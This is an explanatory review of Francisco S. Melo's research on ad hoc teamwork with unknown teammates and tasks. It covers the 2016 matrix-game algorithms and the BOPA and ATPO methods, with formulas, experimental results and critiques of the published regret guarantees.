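# Francisco S. Melo's research on ad hoc teamwork with unknown teammates

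## The problem of joining an unknown team, and how Melo divided it

Ad hoc teamwork is the artificial intelligence problem of building an agent (a program or robot that chooses its own actions) that can join a team it has never met and help, with no plan or signalling system agreed beforehand. Francisco S. Melo, a computer scientist at Instituto Superior Técnico and the research institute INESC-ID in Lisbon, works on a harder version, in which nobody tells the newcomer what the team is trying to do. He set out this version with Alberto Sardinha, then a colleague in Lisbon and now at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio). João G. Ribeiro's thesis, *Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments* (2025), which Melo and Sardinha supervised, collects most of the algorithms that followed. In INESC-ID's *Research Project FA9550-19-1-0020*, a collaboration with PUC-Rio, the group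 studied the problem in teams that mix people and robots.

### The 2010 challenge

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed the problem with a story in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. You are walking through a park in a foreign country when a cyclist falls and injures himself badly. A few strangers run over to help. Somebody should call an ambulance, somebody should check that the man is breathing, and somebody should look for a doctor or a policeman. But nobody knows who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who runs fast, and the helpers don't all speak the same language. They share the same goal but have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, so each has to judge what the others can do and how they will react. If you know first aid, you should probably examine the victim, unless someone else turns out to be a doctor.

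Teams of agents in 2010 rarely faced this problem, because one group of programmers usually programmed the whole team. Robot soccer teams, for instance, had agreements built in before they played. Stone and colleagues expected that to change as agents stayed in use for longer. Rescue robots from different countries might meet at an earthquake site, or a new purchasing program might have to work alongside old ones that nobody can alter any more. In such cases, the designer controls only one agent, the ad hoc agent, and cannot change its teammates.

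The same paper contains a method for scoring candidates, which Melo's group has continued to use. The tester needs a domain of tasks and a pool of agents competent in that domain. In each round, the tester draws a task $d$ and, from the pool, a team $B$ whose expected score on $d$ reaches a set minimum. The tester then removes one member at random, leaving $B^-$, adds the candidate $a_0$, and records the score $s(\{a_0\} \cup B^-, d)$. A rival candidate $a_1$ joins the same $B^-$ for the same task. The candidate with the higher total after many rounds is the better ad hoc teammate.

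The score is for the whole team, so an agent that does its own job well but gets in its teammates' way will do badly. The result also applies only to the domain and pool of teammates used in the test. Stone and colleagues let the candidate know both in advance, though not which teammates it has drawn, and they set the difficulty by varying the range of tasks and teammates. Sixteen years later, in *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2026) ran essentially this test. They timed the original team, replaced a random member with the ad hoc agent, and counted the steps the new team needed to finish.

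### Three parts

Melo and Sardinha's *Ad hoc teamwork by learning teammates' task* (published online in 2015 and in a journal issue in 2016, and cited in later work as 2016) starts with a more everyday example. A company sells PC packages, each with a monitor and a desktop computer. Two programs buy the parts and assemble the packages. Each program can do either job, but one specialises in monitors and the other in desktops. The company earns most when each program buys the part it specialises in and both order from the same supplier, which saves on shipping. The programs have started to crash, and rewriting them would cost too much, so the company substitutes a general-purpose agent whenever one fails.

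That agent has to find out which of the two programs it is replacing and how the remaining program makes its purchases, and then decide what to buy. Melo and Sardinha call these jobs task identification, teammate identification and planning, and they argue that researchers should formulate ad hoc teamwork around all three. In *HOTSPOT*, Ribeiro, Henriques and colleagues (2024) describe the jobs in everyday words as working out what the others are doing, who among them is doing which part of it, and how to contribute.

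Most earlier researchers had skipped the "what" by assuming that the task was known. In one of the first studies, Stone and Sarit Kraus paired a teacher with a learner, and the two took turns choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. The teacher knew the payoff distribution of every option and knew that the learner always picked the option with the highest average payoff so far. The problem was to calculate when the teacher should give up some payoff to show the learner something useful. In 2013, Doran Chakraborty and Stone dropped the assumption of known behaviour but kept the known task. As Ribeiro points out, knowing both the task and the teammates turns ad hoc teamwork into a planning problem, and knowing only the task brings it close to learning in games, which already had a large literature. Assuming a known task therefore made the problem much easier to approach. Stone and colleagues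 had also more or less invited this assumption, since they expected the first responses to their challenge to restrict the range of tasks and teammates.

Melo and Sardinha maintain that task identification was already implicit in the 2010 description. The cyclist example supports this poorly, since the goal is the one thing everyone in the park is sure of. The scoring procedure supports it better, because the tester draws a new task in every round, and Stone and colleagues say that the candidate knows the domain but don't say that it is told the task.

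The three parts are hard to separate, because an action is evidence about a goal only under some assumption about how the actor chooses. Suppose the replacement agent has just bought a monitor panel, and the surviving program then buys a motherboard. If that program always buys the part for its own speciality, it must be the desktop specialist, and the newcomer is replacing the monitor specialist. But if it buys whatever has the highest payoff given its partner's last purchase, the motherboard is no evidence of its speciality, because with the payoffs in Melo and Sardinha's example a motherboard is the best reply to a panel whichever program has crashed. That rule, in turn, predicts nothing until the payoffs are known, and they depend on the task.

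### The working vocabulary

Melo and Sardinha model each possible task as a *fully cooperative matrix game*, in which all the agents act simultaneously and receive the same payoff, determined by their combined actions. Suppose the monitor specialist has crashed. If the newcomer buys a panel and its teammate a motherboard, both from supplier A, the company makes 6 dollars. If both buy panels, from different suppliers, it loses 24 dollars because it can't make a PC package from two monitors. Identifying the team's task then means working out which payoff table is correct.

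A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, for example "order from supplier A seven times in ten, whatever happened last time". A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. If a teammate buys a motherboard from supplier A, the best response is to buy the panel from supplier A too, which earns 6 dollars instead of the 4 from supplier B.

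In a matrix game, only the agents' memory carries over from one round to the next. For tasks in which the world changes, the Lisbon group uses a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At each step, the agent sees the full state $x$ of the world, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(x,a)$. The world then moves to a new state $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x,a)$. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In one of the group's test problems, four predators try to surround a prey on a five-by-five grid, and the state consists of the positions of all five animals.

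With several agents, the next state depends on what everybody does. The formal models treat the teammates as one combined agent, written $-\alpha$, with the ad hoc agent as $\alpha$. Given the teammates' policy $\pi^{-\alpha}$, one can average over their actions:

$$P^{\alpha}(y \mid x, a^{\alpha}) = \sum_{a^{-\alpha}} P(y \mid x, a^{\alpha}, a^{-\alpha})\, \pi^{-\alpha}(a^{-\alpha} \mid x)$$

The result is an ordinary MDP for the ad hoc agent alone, with the teammates' behavior treated as part of the environment. Several of the later methods therefore try to identify the task and the team as a pair.

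A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, is the same thing except that the agent gets an incomplete or noisy observation $z$ in place of the state. A predator that sees only the cells around it is in this position. It has to work from a *belief*, a probability distribution over what it cannot see. After taking action $a$ and observing $z$, it updates the belief $b_t$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{\rho}\, O(z \mid y, a) \sum_{x} P(y \mid x, a)\, b_t(x)$$

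Here $O(z \mid y,a)$ is the probability of observing $z$ when the new state is $y$, and $\rho$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A predator that looks around and sees no prey shifts its probability towards the cells out of view. An agent can also hold a belief about the target task. For example, the replacement agent in the PC company starts by giving equal probability to the two programs it might be replacing.

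Those two possibilities make up its *library*, the finite set of tasks, teams or task-and-team pairs that the ad hoc agent considers possible, with a model or a policy for each. Most of the methods depend heavily on a library. They identify the task, the team or both by choosing among entries that somebody wrote or trained earlier, and Ribeiro and colleagues state in HOTSPOT that they don't address tasks the robot has never performed.

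### Neighbouring problems

Task identification is much like inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches an expert and works out which reward function best explains the expert's behaviour. In both, the learner gets no feedback on its guesses. According to Melo and Sardinha, the difference is that the ad hoc agent acts alongside the expert, whose choices depend on what the agent has done. The agent therefore influences some of the evidence it learns from, as when the expert buys a motherboard because the agent bought a panel. The agent also has to start acting before it has identified the task.

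In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, using a reward it receives after each action. Melo and Sardinha's ad hoc agent receives no reward. Its payoff tables are only its own hypotheses, and its teammates may represent the task quite differently or not at all. Another of the group's agents does use a reward signal, and it keeps learning a model of its environment. Ribeiro, Rodrigues and colleagues describe it in *TEAMSTER* (2024), the reprinted abstract of a 2023 article.

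Zero-shot coordination is the problem most closely related to ad hoc teamwork. Two agents train separately on the same task and then have to work together the first time they meet. Each knows the task and knows that the other has computed an optimal way for the pair to perform it, which leaves only teammate identification. An ad hoc agent can't assume this about its teammates, who may be old hand-written programs or people performing below their best. Whether zero-shot coordination is therefore a separate problem is partly a question of terminology. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023) accept in *Making Friends in the Dark* that it can be seen as a form of ad hoc teamwork, whereas Ribeiro's thesis two years later treats the two as separate.

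### What each method has to see

The group's methods differ most in what the ad hoc agent must observe while it works. Seeing the full state and seeing the teammates' actions are separate requirements. An agent might see that its teammate is still in the same square without seeing whether the teammate chose to wait or tried to move and failed. Both requirements are hard to meet outside simulations because robots have imperfect sensors and people do not announce each action.

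The 2016 algorithms rely entirely on observing teammates' actions. BOPA, which Ribeiro, Faria and colleagues introduced in *Helping People on the Fly* (2021), instead infers the task from changes in the state. ATPO, from *Making Friends in the Dark*, works from partial observations. HOTSPOT uses a related method on a real robot that can also ask its human partner questions. RecBayes replaces hand-built models with a trained classifier to handle much larger worlds.

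| Work | Must the ad hoc agent see the full state? | Must it see the teammates' actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Melo and Sardinha, two algorithms (2016) | Does not arise: a matrix game has no changing state | Yes |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, BOPA (2021) | Yes | No |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, ATPO (2023) | No | No |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, TEAMSTER (2023) | Yes | Yes |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, HOTSPOT (2024) | No: sensor readings, plus whatever the human says | No |
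| Ribeiro and colleagues, RecBayes (2026) | No, in training or in use | No, in training or in use |

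## Inferring the task from teammates' actions: the 2016 algorithms

Melo and Sardinha's algorithms, based on their three-part division, give the ad hoc agent a library of possible tasks, and it must infer the target task from its teammates' behaviour alone. Each task $\tau$ is a fully cooperative matrix game with payoff table $U_\tau$. The target task $T^*$ is drawn from the library with known probabilities, and the agents then play that game repeatedly. The ad hoc agent observes every agent's action in each round but never observes a payoff.

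To read anything into those actions, it needs an assumption about how the teammates choose. Melo and Sardinha assume that the teammates, treated as one combined agent, remember the last $N$ rounds and pick an action with the highest average payoff against what the ad hoc agent did in them:

$$\hat V(a^{-\alpha}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} U_{T^*}\big(a^{\alpha}(n-t),\, a^{-\alpha}\big)$$

With $N=1$, the teammate always plays a best response to the ad hoc agent's last action and does not look ahead. The only thing left to identify about the teammate is how it chooses among tied best responses. The ad hoc agent is supposed to work this out, but both algorithms instead assume that the teammate chooses among them with equal probability.

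### Two rounds of PC assembly

In the PC company, supplier A charges 10 dollars for a panel, 7 for a motherboard and 2 for shipping. Supplier B charges 7 for either part and 5 for shipping. The company pays for shipping twice unless both orders go to the same supplier. A finished package sells for 25 dollars. Production costs rise by 2 dollars if the surviving program does the job it doesn't specialise in. With a shared supplier, the company makes 6 dollars if the roles are right (25 − 17 − 2 from A, or 25 − 14 − 5 from B) and 4 if they are swapped.

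Suppose the desktop specialist has crashed, so the newcomer should buy motherboards. In the first round there is no history, so both agents choose at random. Say the newcomer buys a panel from B and the survivor buys a panel from A, which loses the company 24 dollars.

In both payoff tables, the newcomer's best response to a panel from A is a motherboard from A, worth 6 dollars if the desktop specialist is missing and 4 dollars if the monitor specialist is. The newcomer also predicts that its teammate will buy a motherboard from B, which both tables give as the best response to the newcomer's own panel from B. The prediction is correct, but because each agent has responded to the other's previous purchase, the company ends up with two motherboards and loses 21 dollars.

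Oddly, the first algorithm as printed has the agent predict its teammate's next action but choose its own in reply to the teammate's previous one. With a one-round memory, round three would repeat round one, and the pair would alternate forever between losing 24 dollars and losing 21. Melo and Sardinha's test program made about 5 dollars a round, so it must have differed from the printed rule.

### Learning by scoring predictions

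The first algorithm, the online learner, uses methods from prediction with expert advice, a standard problem. It has one "expert" for each task in the library. The expert for task $\tau$ assumes that $\tau$ is the target, predicts the teammate's next action by the best-response rule, and recommends an action for the ad hoc agent.

After each round, every expert incurs a loss equal to the probability it had placed on actions the teammate did not take. An expert that was certain and right loses 0, and one that was certain and wrong loses 1. If $L_\tau$ is an expert's total loss so far and $E_\tau$ its probabilities for each joint action, the learner averages the experts like this:

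$$P(h,a)=\frac{\sum_{\tau} e^{-\gamma_n L_\tau(h)}\,E_\tau(h,a)}{\sum_{\tau} e^{-\gamma_n L_\tau(h)}}$$

Here $h$ is the history and $\gamma_n$ is a learning rate, which sets how sharply the learner reduces the weight of an expert that predicts badly. The learner then takes its part of the most probable joint action. This takes little computation and needs no planning in advance, but it ignores how the learner's own actions will change what the teammate does next.

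### Planning with a hidden task

The second algorithm does take account of this. Melo and Sardinha set the problem up as a POMDP whose state combines the last $N$ joint actions, which the agent sees, with the target task, which it doesn't. When the teammate takes action $a^{-\alpha}$, the agent updates its belief about the task by Bayes' rule:

$$p_{n+1}(\tau) = \xi\, E^{-\alpha}_{\tau}(h, a^{-\alpha})\, p_n(\tau)$$

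Here $E^{-\alpha}_{\tau}$ is the expert's prediction of the teammate's action, and $\xi$ is the normalising constant. If the teammate's actual action was not a best response under a given task, that task's probability falls to zero and stays there.

This works for a teammate that never errs, but a single mistake by a real teammate could permanently rule out the true task. Barrett, Stone and colleagues had already faced the same problem when choosing among models of teammates in *Teamwork with Limited Knowledge of Teammates* (2013). They replaced Bayes' rule with a gentler update, in which one wrong prediction reduces a model's weight by at most a tenth before rescaling. Melo and Sardinha suggest letting the teammate choose any action within a known margin of the best. The online learner is less vulnerable to this problem because its exponential weights never reach zero.

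The planner chooses an action and a prediction together. If $\ell$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong and $u$ the expected payoff, its reward under task $\tau$ is

$$r = (1-\ell)\,u \;-\; \ell\,\max|U_\tau|$$

The second term stops an agent that expects a negative payoff from shrinking the penalty by predicting badly on purpose. In Melo and Sardinha's tests, the combined reward did best on both prediction and payoff. The agent ignored payoffs when rewarded only for prediction, and its predictions were essentially random when it was rewarded only for payoff.

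Because the model includes the teammate's reply rule, the planner can predict that buying a motherboard from A now will lead the teammate to buy a panel from A next round. Stone and colleagues had already planned how to lead a best-response teammate to the best joint action, and Agmon and Stone extended the idea to several teammates, but in both cases the ad hoc agent knew the task. Melo and Sardinha's planner can also use its influence to identify the task, by choosing actions that provoke different replies under different tasks.

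### Perfect prediction of the wrong task

This could matter in the PC example. The best reply to any purchase is the same in both games, so a newcomer can predict every purchase correctly while earning 4 dollars a round in the wrong role.

The survivor's purchase can reveal the task with a two-round memory, but not with a one-round memory. Suppose the newcomer buys a panel from B and then a motherboard from B. The survivor then chooses the purchase with the best average payoff against those two. If the survivor is the desktop specialist, a motherboard from B averages −6.50 dollars and a panel from B −7.50, so it buys the motherboard. If it is the monitor specialist, the two figures are swapped and it buys the panel.

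Melo and Sardinha ran each agent 1,000 times for 100 rounds. They also tested a planner that knew the task, and an agent using Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, which unlike the others received the payoffs. The average total payoffs in dollars were:

| Agent | Knew the task? | One-round memory | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP planner | No | 571 | 571 | 572 |
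| Online learner | No | 506 | 504 | 498 |
| Planner that knew the task | Yes | 523 | 531 | 541 |
| Q-learning | No, but saw payoffs | 427 | 273 | −113 |

Q-learning did worse with longer memories because it had many more situations to learn about. The online learner's total of around 500 is about what an agent would score if it settled into the right role half the time. Melo and Sardinha say the POMDP planner led because it works out the task early and steers the teammate into the better pairing.

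That explanation can't be right for the one-round memory, where the two tasks produce identical replies and a planner that starts with a 50/50 belief keeps it. If the two tasks had come up equally often, no such agent could have averaged more than 5 dollars a round, or 500 in total. But from the worked example onwards, Melo and Sardinha fix the desktop specialist as the missing program. Under a 50/50 belief, the best opening purchase is a motherboard from A, because the worst likely mistakes cost less. A planner that kept making this purchase would earn about 587 dollars without learning anything, so the 571 may be largely due to which program happened to be missing.

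It is also strange that the planner that knew the task scored only 523. Melo and Sardinha attribute this to discounting. Both planners multiply a payoff's value by 0.95 for each round they wait for it, so the informed one supposedly prefers coordinating immediately, even in the wrong roles, to paying to move the teammate. With a three-round memory, it did earn a higher discounted payoff. But the dollar amounts don't support this explanation. An informed agent can start in the right role and let the teammate adapt. Even if the pair start in the wrong roles with a one-round memory, switching costs 20 to 25 dollars once and then gains 2 dollars a round, which is worth 38 dollars after discounting. The uninformed planner also used the same discount, so something else must have lowered the informed one's score.

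### The regret guarantees

Melo and Sardinha also offer a theorem about each algorithm. Both concern *regret*, meaning how much worse an agent does over time than the best single option it could have followed. For the online learner, this is its total prediction loss minus that of the best expert. Theorem 1 is the claim that, with $|E|$ tasks in the library and a learning rate of $\gamma_t = \sqrt{2\ln|E|}\;t^{-1/4}$, the regret after $n$ rounds of any history is at most

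$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln|E|}$$

The theorem is false. If it were true, going from 5 tasks to 50 would raise the worst case by only a little over half. The argument against it below is a recalculation from the printed formulas, not a published criticism.

The proof depends on a lemma about two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and a random quantity $X$, and the lemma is false as stated. Setting $\alpha=\beta$ reduces it to $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^X] \le \mathbb{E}[X]$, but Jensen's inequality gives $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^X] \ge \mathbb{E}[X]$. For instance, if $X$ is 0 or −1 with equal probability, the left side is about −0.38 and the right side is −0.5. Melo and Sardinha adapted the lemma from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning and Games* (2006), where a minus sign in front of the logarithm makes the inequality correct.

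A better proof would not save the result, because a simple history breaks it. Take two tasks whose experts always make opposite predictions, and let the teammate's actions fit one task in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. After each odd round the learner leans towards the expert that has just been right, which is about to be wrong. Each pair of rounds adds about $\gamma_t/4$ to the regret. Because $\gamma_t$ shrinks only as $t^{-1/4}$, these additions sum to roughly $0.196\,n^{3/4}$. At $n = 10{,}000$ the regret is about 196, against a supposed maximum of 59. (The step-by-step update in the printed algorithm differs slightly from the formula in the proof, and gives about 177.)

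Changing the learning rate can't make the stated constant correct either. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, proved that when the length of the game isn't known in advance, the best possible guarantee for two experts is about $0.653\sqrt{t}$. The bound in Theorem 1 is lower, at $0.589\sqrt{n}$. A better rate can, however, restore growth in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use a rate proportional to $t^{-1/2}$ and prove a bound with twice the constant in Theorem 1, plus a small extra term. Harvey and colleagues note that suitable step sizes reduce the factor from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$.

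These problems do little damage to the algorithm if the teammate behaves as assumed. Such a teammate couldn't produce the alternating history, because the expert for the true task never assigns zero probability to the teammate's actions. If there is always a single best response, that expert makes no errors. In a game with two actions, a learner can then discard every expert that errs and follow the majority of the rest. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this produces at most $\log_2 |E|$ mistakes, so fifty tasks would lead to at most five wrong predictions. This is a much sounder reason than Theorem 1 to expect a larger library to do little harm.

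According to Theorem 2, the POMDP planner's average regret per round tends to zero. The proof bounds the exponential of a sum by a sum of exponentials, which fails in general. The PC example with a one-round memory also contradicts the theorem if regret is measured, as in the proof, against the same planner told the true task at the start. The informed planner can earn 6 dollars a round, but the uninformed one never learns which of the two tasks it faces and can't average more than 5 dollars across them. In at least one task, it therefore falls behind by about a dollar or more every round.

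### Larger games and a moving prey

To test the algorithms on larger problems, Melo and Sardinha generated games with random payoffs between −300 and 500 and gave the teammates a two-round memory. With two agents and two actions each, neither algorithm's performance clearly declined as the library grew from 5 to 50 tasks. The planner did slightly better than the online learner, and both beat Q-learning. These tests are better evidence for the planner than the PC example is, because the target task varied from run to run and the tasks had no built-in symmetry.

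Computing time limits the planner. Its state space includes every possible recent history, and the number of histories is the number of joint actions raised to the power $N$. Two agents with four actions each have 256 possible two-round histories; with fifty actions each, they have 6.25 million. Melo and Sardinha could not report POMDP results for more than four actions per agent or, in games with two actions each, for more than five agents. They ran the online learner with up to fifty actions and twenty agents.

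Melo and Sardinha tested only the online learner in the pursuit domain, where the world changes from step to step. Two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap around. To catch it, they must stand on either side of it in a particular arrangement. Each of the four possible arrangements is a separate task, and only the teammate knows which one is required. For every arrangement and every combination of predator and prey positions, Melo and Sardinha computed the long-run value of each joint move. They used these values as payoffs, so the online learner can treat each combination of positions as a matrix game.

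For comparison they used the method of Barrett and colleagues, a forerunner of the later PLASTIC algorithms. This method knows the task from the start. It keeps a library of teammate models, reweights them by how well they predict, and plans by simulating many possible futures. As expected, it collected more payoff than the online learner, which has to infer the task from a predator's moves, and the early moves towards the prey look much the same whichever arrangement the predator is aiming for. Average capture times differed by fewer than 15 steps, which was not statistically significant.

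A gap of 15 steps may not be small on such a small grid. When Barrett and colleagues selected competent four-predator teams, they required an average capture time below 15 steps on a grid of the same size, though their predators had to surround the prey on all four sides. The lack of significance therefore doesn't show that having to infer the task didn't slow the capture.

Barrett and colleagues tested with 41 types of teammate written by students who had heard nothing about ad hoc teamwork. Melo and Sardinha instead programmed their teammates to follow the best-response rule that their algorithms assume, so their experiments don't show what happens when a teammate ignores the newcomer, plans ahead or makes mistakes. Ribeiro later described their approach as tailored to one-shot games with no changing environment. The pursuit test does apply it to a changing environment, but only for an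 agent that can see the whole grid and each move its partner chooses.

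## Identifying the task and team without seeing actions or the full state

A robot working among people rarely sees as much as the online learner did in the pursuit test, because its sensors are imperfect and people don't announce their actions. It also lacks a reward signal. In a simulation, the programmer writes a rule that rewards the agent when the team makes progress. A device that did this in a real building would have to recognise progress on the team's task, and anyone able to set it up could tell the robot the task directly.

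The group's algorithms BOPA (2021) and ATPO (2023) work without observing the teammates' actions or receiving a reward. Both compare the agent's observations with those each model in a library predicted.

### BOPA: changes of state as evidence

BOPA (Bayesian Online Prediction for Ad hoc teamwork) still needs to see the full state. Each entry in its library pairs a task with a policy the teammates might follow. BOPA reduces each pair to an MDP for the ad hoc agent alone, so the transition probabilities $P_k(y \mid x,a)$ already include the habits of team $k$. A change of state is therefore evidence about who the teammates are and what they want, and BOPA updates its belief about the models by Bayes' rule:

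$$p_{t+1}(k) \propto P_k(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)\; p_t(k)$$

Suppose the teammate would head left under model 1 and right under model 2, and that moves fail one time in five. If the teammate is next seen one cell to the left, the agent can rule out model 2, because that outcome had probability 0.8 under model 1 and zero under model 2. If the teammate hasn't moved, the agent's belief doesn't change, because both models gave that outcome a probability of 0.2. The agent never has to decide whether its teammate waited or tried to move and failed. But it can only learn about the task through the team's behaviour, so BOPA can't distinguish between two tasks that make a team move in the same way.

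Ribeiro reports simulated tests in Panic Buttons, a grid game where agents must press all the buttons at the same time. The library held three button layouts. With a teammate that played optimally, BOPA finished in 3.3, 4.7 and 5.8 steps on grids three, four and five cells wide. An agent that knew the layout took 2.7, 4.0 and 5.3 steps, and one that moved at random took 25, 47 and 105. When the teammate skipped its move 30% of the time, BOPA needed 8.5 steps on the largest grid, compared with 6.7 for the agent that knew the layout.

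With a teammate that moved at random, the two took 169 and 86 steps. Ribeiro concludes that BOPA identified the layout "with great certainty" for every kind of teammate, but a random teammate's moves contain no information about the layout. A trial ends only when the pair have pressed the right buttons, and the agent is most likely to be standing on the right one when its belief favours the right layout. The probability it assigns to that layout at the last step could therefore be high even if it had learned nothing. The results with competent teammates are much better evidence. The group also ran BOPA on a robot with a human partner.

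### ATPO: a belief about the world inside each model

ATPO (Ad hoc Teamwork for Partially Observable environments) also works without observing the full state. It first appeared in a preprint, *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022), and Ribeiro and colleagues published a version with many more tests the following year. The library now consists of $K$ POMDPs, one for each combination of task and team. The ad hoc agent must have the same actions and possible observations in all of them, but the states can differ. For example, the states for a cleaning task can include which rooms are dirty, while those for an exploration task can leave this out.

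The agent keeps a separate belief $b_{k,t}$ about the state for every model, each on the assumption that the model is correct. It takes action $a$ and then observes $z$. Under model $k$, the probability of that observation was

$$w_k = \sum_{x,y} O_k(z \mid y, a)\; P_k(y \mid x, a)\; b_{k,t}(x)$$

From right to left, the factors are the chance that the world was in state $x$, the chance that it moved to $y$ given the agent's action and team $k$'s habits, and the chance that the sensors report $z$ in state $y$. The sum covers every way the observation could have come about. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each model:

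$$p_{t+1}(k) = \frac{w_k\, p_t(k)}{\sum_{j} w_j\, p_t(j)}$$

The published formula has an extra factor, the probability that the agent would choose the action it took. This factor depends only on the history, so it is the same for every model and cancels. The action still matters because $P_k$ and $O_k$ depend on it. For example, seeing a wall after a step to the left suggests a different position from seeing one after a step to the right.

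Suppose two models have equal priors, and an observation has probability 0.6 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The first model's new probability is $(0.5 \times 0.6)/(0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.75$. A second such observation raises it to $0.45/(0.45+0.05) = 0.9$. Each one triples the odds in favor of the first model, so a third would bring its probability to about 0.96. An observation that is equally likely under both models leaves their probabilities unchanged, however improbable it is.

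The agent also updates each state belief $b_{k,t}$ with the usual POMDP rule. The normalising constant in that rule is $w_k$, so weighing the models takes almost no extra computation.

To act, ATPO averages the policies that are best for the individual models:

$$\pi_t(a) = \sum_{k} p_t(k)\; \hat\pi_k(a \mid b_{k,t})$$

BOPA does the same, but uses the known state instead of the belief. This amounts to drawing a model at random according to the current probabilities, following its policy for one step and then drawing again. The PLASTIC algorithms instead follow the policy for the team that currently seems most likely. When ATPO gives the right model a probability of 0.7, it follows the wrong policy three steps in ten, though this doesn't change its actions when the policies agree.

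### A guarantee with a slip in it

Ribeiro and colleagues also give an upper bound on what ATPO loses by not knowing the true model $m^*$. The loss at each step is the expected reward given up by taking the chosen action instead of the best one under $m^*$. Compared with an agent that knows $m^*$, the total loss after $T$ steps is supposed to be at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{T}}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ln\frac{1}{p_t(m^*)} \;+\; \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}}\;\frac{R_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

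where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. This can't be right. Suppose two tasks produce identical observations, but going left earns 1 in one of them and going right earns 1 in the other. Set $\gamma = 0$, so that only the immediate reward counts. The belief stays at 50/50 forever and the agent is wrong half the time, so it loses about 50 over 100 steps. The formula allows 17.

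The last line of the proof mistakenly sets a free parameter to $\sqrt{T/2}$, where the second term requires $\sqrt{2/T}$. With the correct value, the first coefficient also becomes $\sqrt{T/2}$. The corrected bound is weaker and implies that the average loss shrinks towards zero if the belief in the true model approaches certainty quickly enough. Ribeiro's thesis repeats the original version. The counterexample is a new calculation, not a published criticism. The error doesn't affect the algorithm, but it means the evidence for ATPO is almost entirely experimental.

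### Eleven domains

The 2022 preprint covered three domains. For the 2023 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used 70 POMDPs from 11 domains, although the library sizes they list add up to 68. Three of the domains are versions of pursuit, with the task, the teammate or both unknown. Six are navigation problems in which two agents must reach two goal cells. One of these uses an open grid, and the others use maps called NTU, ISR, MIT, Pentagon and CIT. The other two domains are an abandoned power plant, where a robot helps a person explore rooms or clean up toxic waste, and Overcooked, where a helper passes onions and plates to a cook.

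On the open grid, the agent sees only the four cells next to it, fails to notice a wall or teammate in them one time in five, and can't see its own position. The tester draws one model from the library for each trial, so the right answer is always available. The comparison agents were:

- an agent that sees the full state and knows the best joint policy;
- an agent with ATPO's limited view that knows the task and team;
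- BOPA, which sees the full state but has to identify the model;
- Random-Picker, which has ATPO's library but follows a randomly chosen policy at each step;
- an agent that acts at random.

Each agent played 32 trials per domain. The average total rewards, leaving out BOPA, were:

| Domain | States | Fully informed | Limited view, knows task and team | ATPO | Random-Picker | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
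| Gridworld | 626 | 95.6 | 93.4 | 86.5 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| Pursuit, unknown task | 626 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 82.6 | 47.6 | 14.6 |
| Pursuit, unknown teammate | 626 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 81.3 | −7.7 |
| Pursuit, both unknown | 626 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 35.3 | 20.7 |
| Power plant | 97 or 105 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 47.4 |
| NTU | 241 | 98.0 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 88.0 |
| Overcooked | 1,730 | 39.1 | 39.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | −46.8 |
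| ISR | 1,807 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 82.6 | 60.6 | −23.3 |
| MIT | 2,163 | 84.5 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 | −71.4 |
| Pentagon | 2,653 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 53.3 | −45.9 |
| CIT | 4,831 | 86.2 | 85.1 | 75.7 | 69.9 | −81.3 |

On a scale where random play is 0% and the fully informed agent is 100%, ATPO scored between 84% (Overcooked) and 99.7% (the power plant). This scale makes ATPO's scores look high, because random play in the harder domains often never finishes the task, which puts 0% at a very low reward. In the navigation domains, the team loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for finishing, so rewards can be converted to steps. ATPO's 90% in gridworld means it finished in about 14 steps, compared with about 5 for the fully informed agent. On the CIT map, 94% means about 25 steps, compared with 15.

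BOPA's results help explain those extra steps. In gridworld, an agent that knows the model but has a limited view takes about two extra steps, and so does one that sees everything but has to identify the model. An agent with both handicaps takes nine extra steps. The pattern is even stronger in ISR and CIT. This is probably because an agent that sees only its neighbouring cells learns little about a teammate outside them. It therefore takes longer to work out what the team is trying to do, and until then it follows the wrong policy part of the time.

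The recorded beliefs fit this explanation. Averaged over the domains, the correct model became the most probable after about 5 steps and reached a probability of about 70% after 10 steps and about 90% after 20. In the hardest domains, it took 10 to 15 steps to become the most probable. Many teams finish sooner than that, so ATPO often completes a task before it is close to certain what the task is. The trials also ran for a fixed 50 to 85 steps even if the team had finished, so some of the evidence behind the later figures may have arrived after the task was done.

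### Where identification made a difference

Ribeiro and colleagues write that ATPO outperformed Random-Picker in the different environments, but in their results Random-Picker did slightly better in Overcooked, NTU and MIT. The differences are too small to show that Random-Picker is the better agent, but they do show that these domains barely test identification. On the NTU map, the fully informed agent finishes in three steps, which leaves little time to identify anything.

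Overcooked is a poor test of ATPO for other reasons too. The agent sees the full state without noise, and only the cook's policy varies. Even the fully informed agent averaged 39, with a standard deviation of 61, which suggests it failed to deliver the soup in about a third of its trials. One of the four possible cooks acts at random, which may explain many of the failures.

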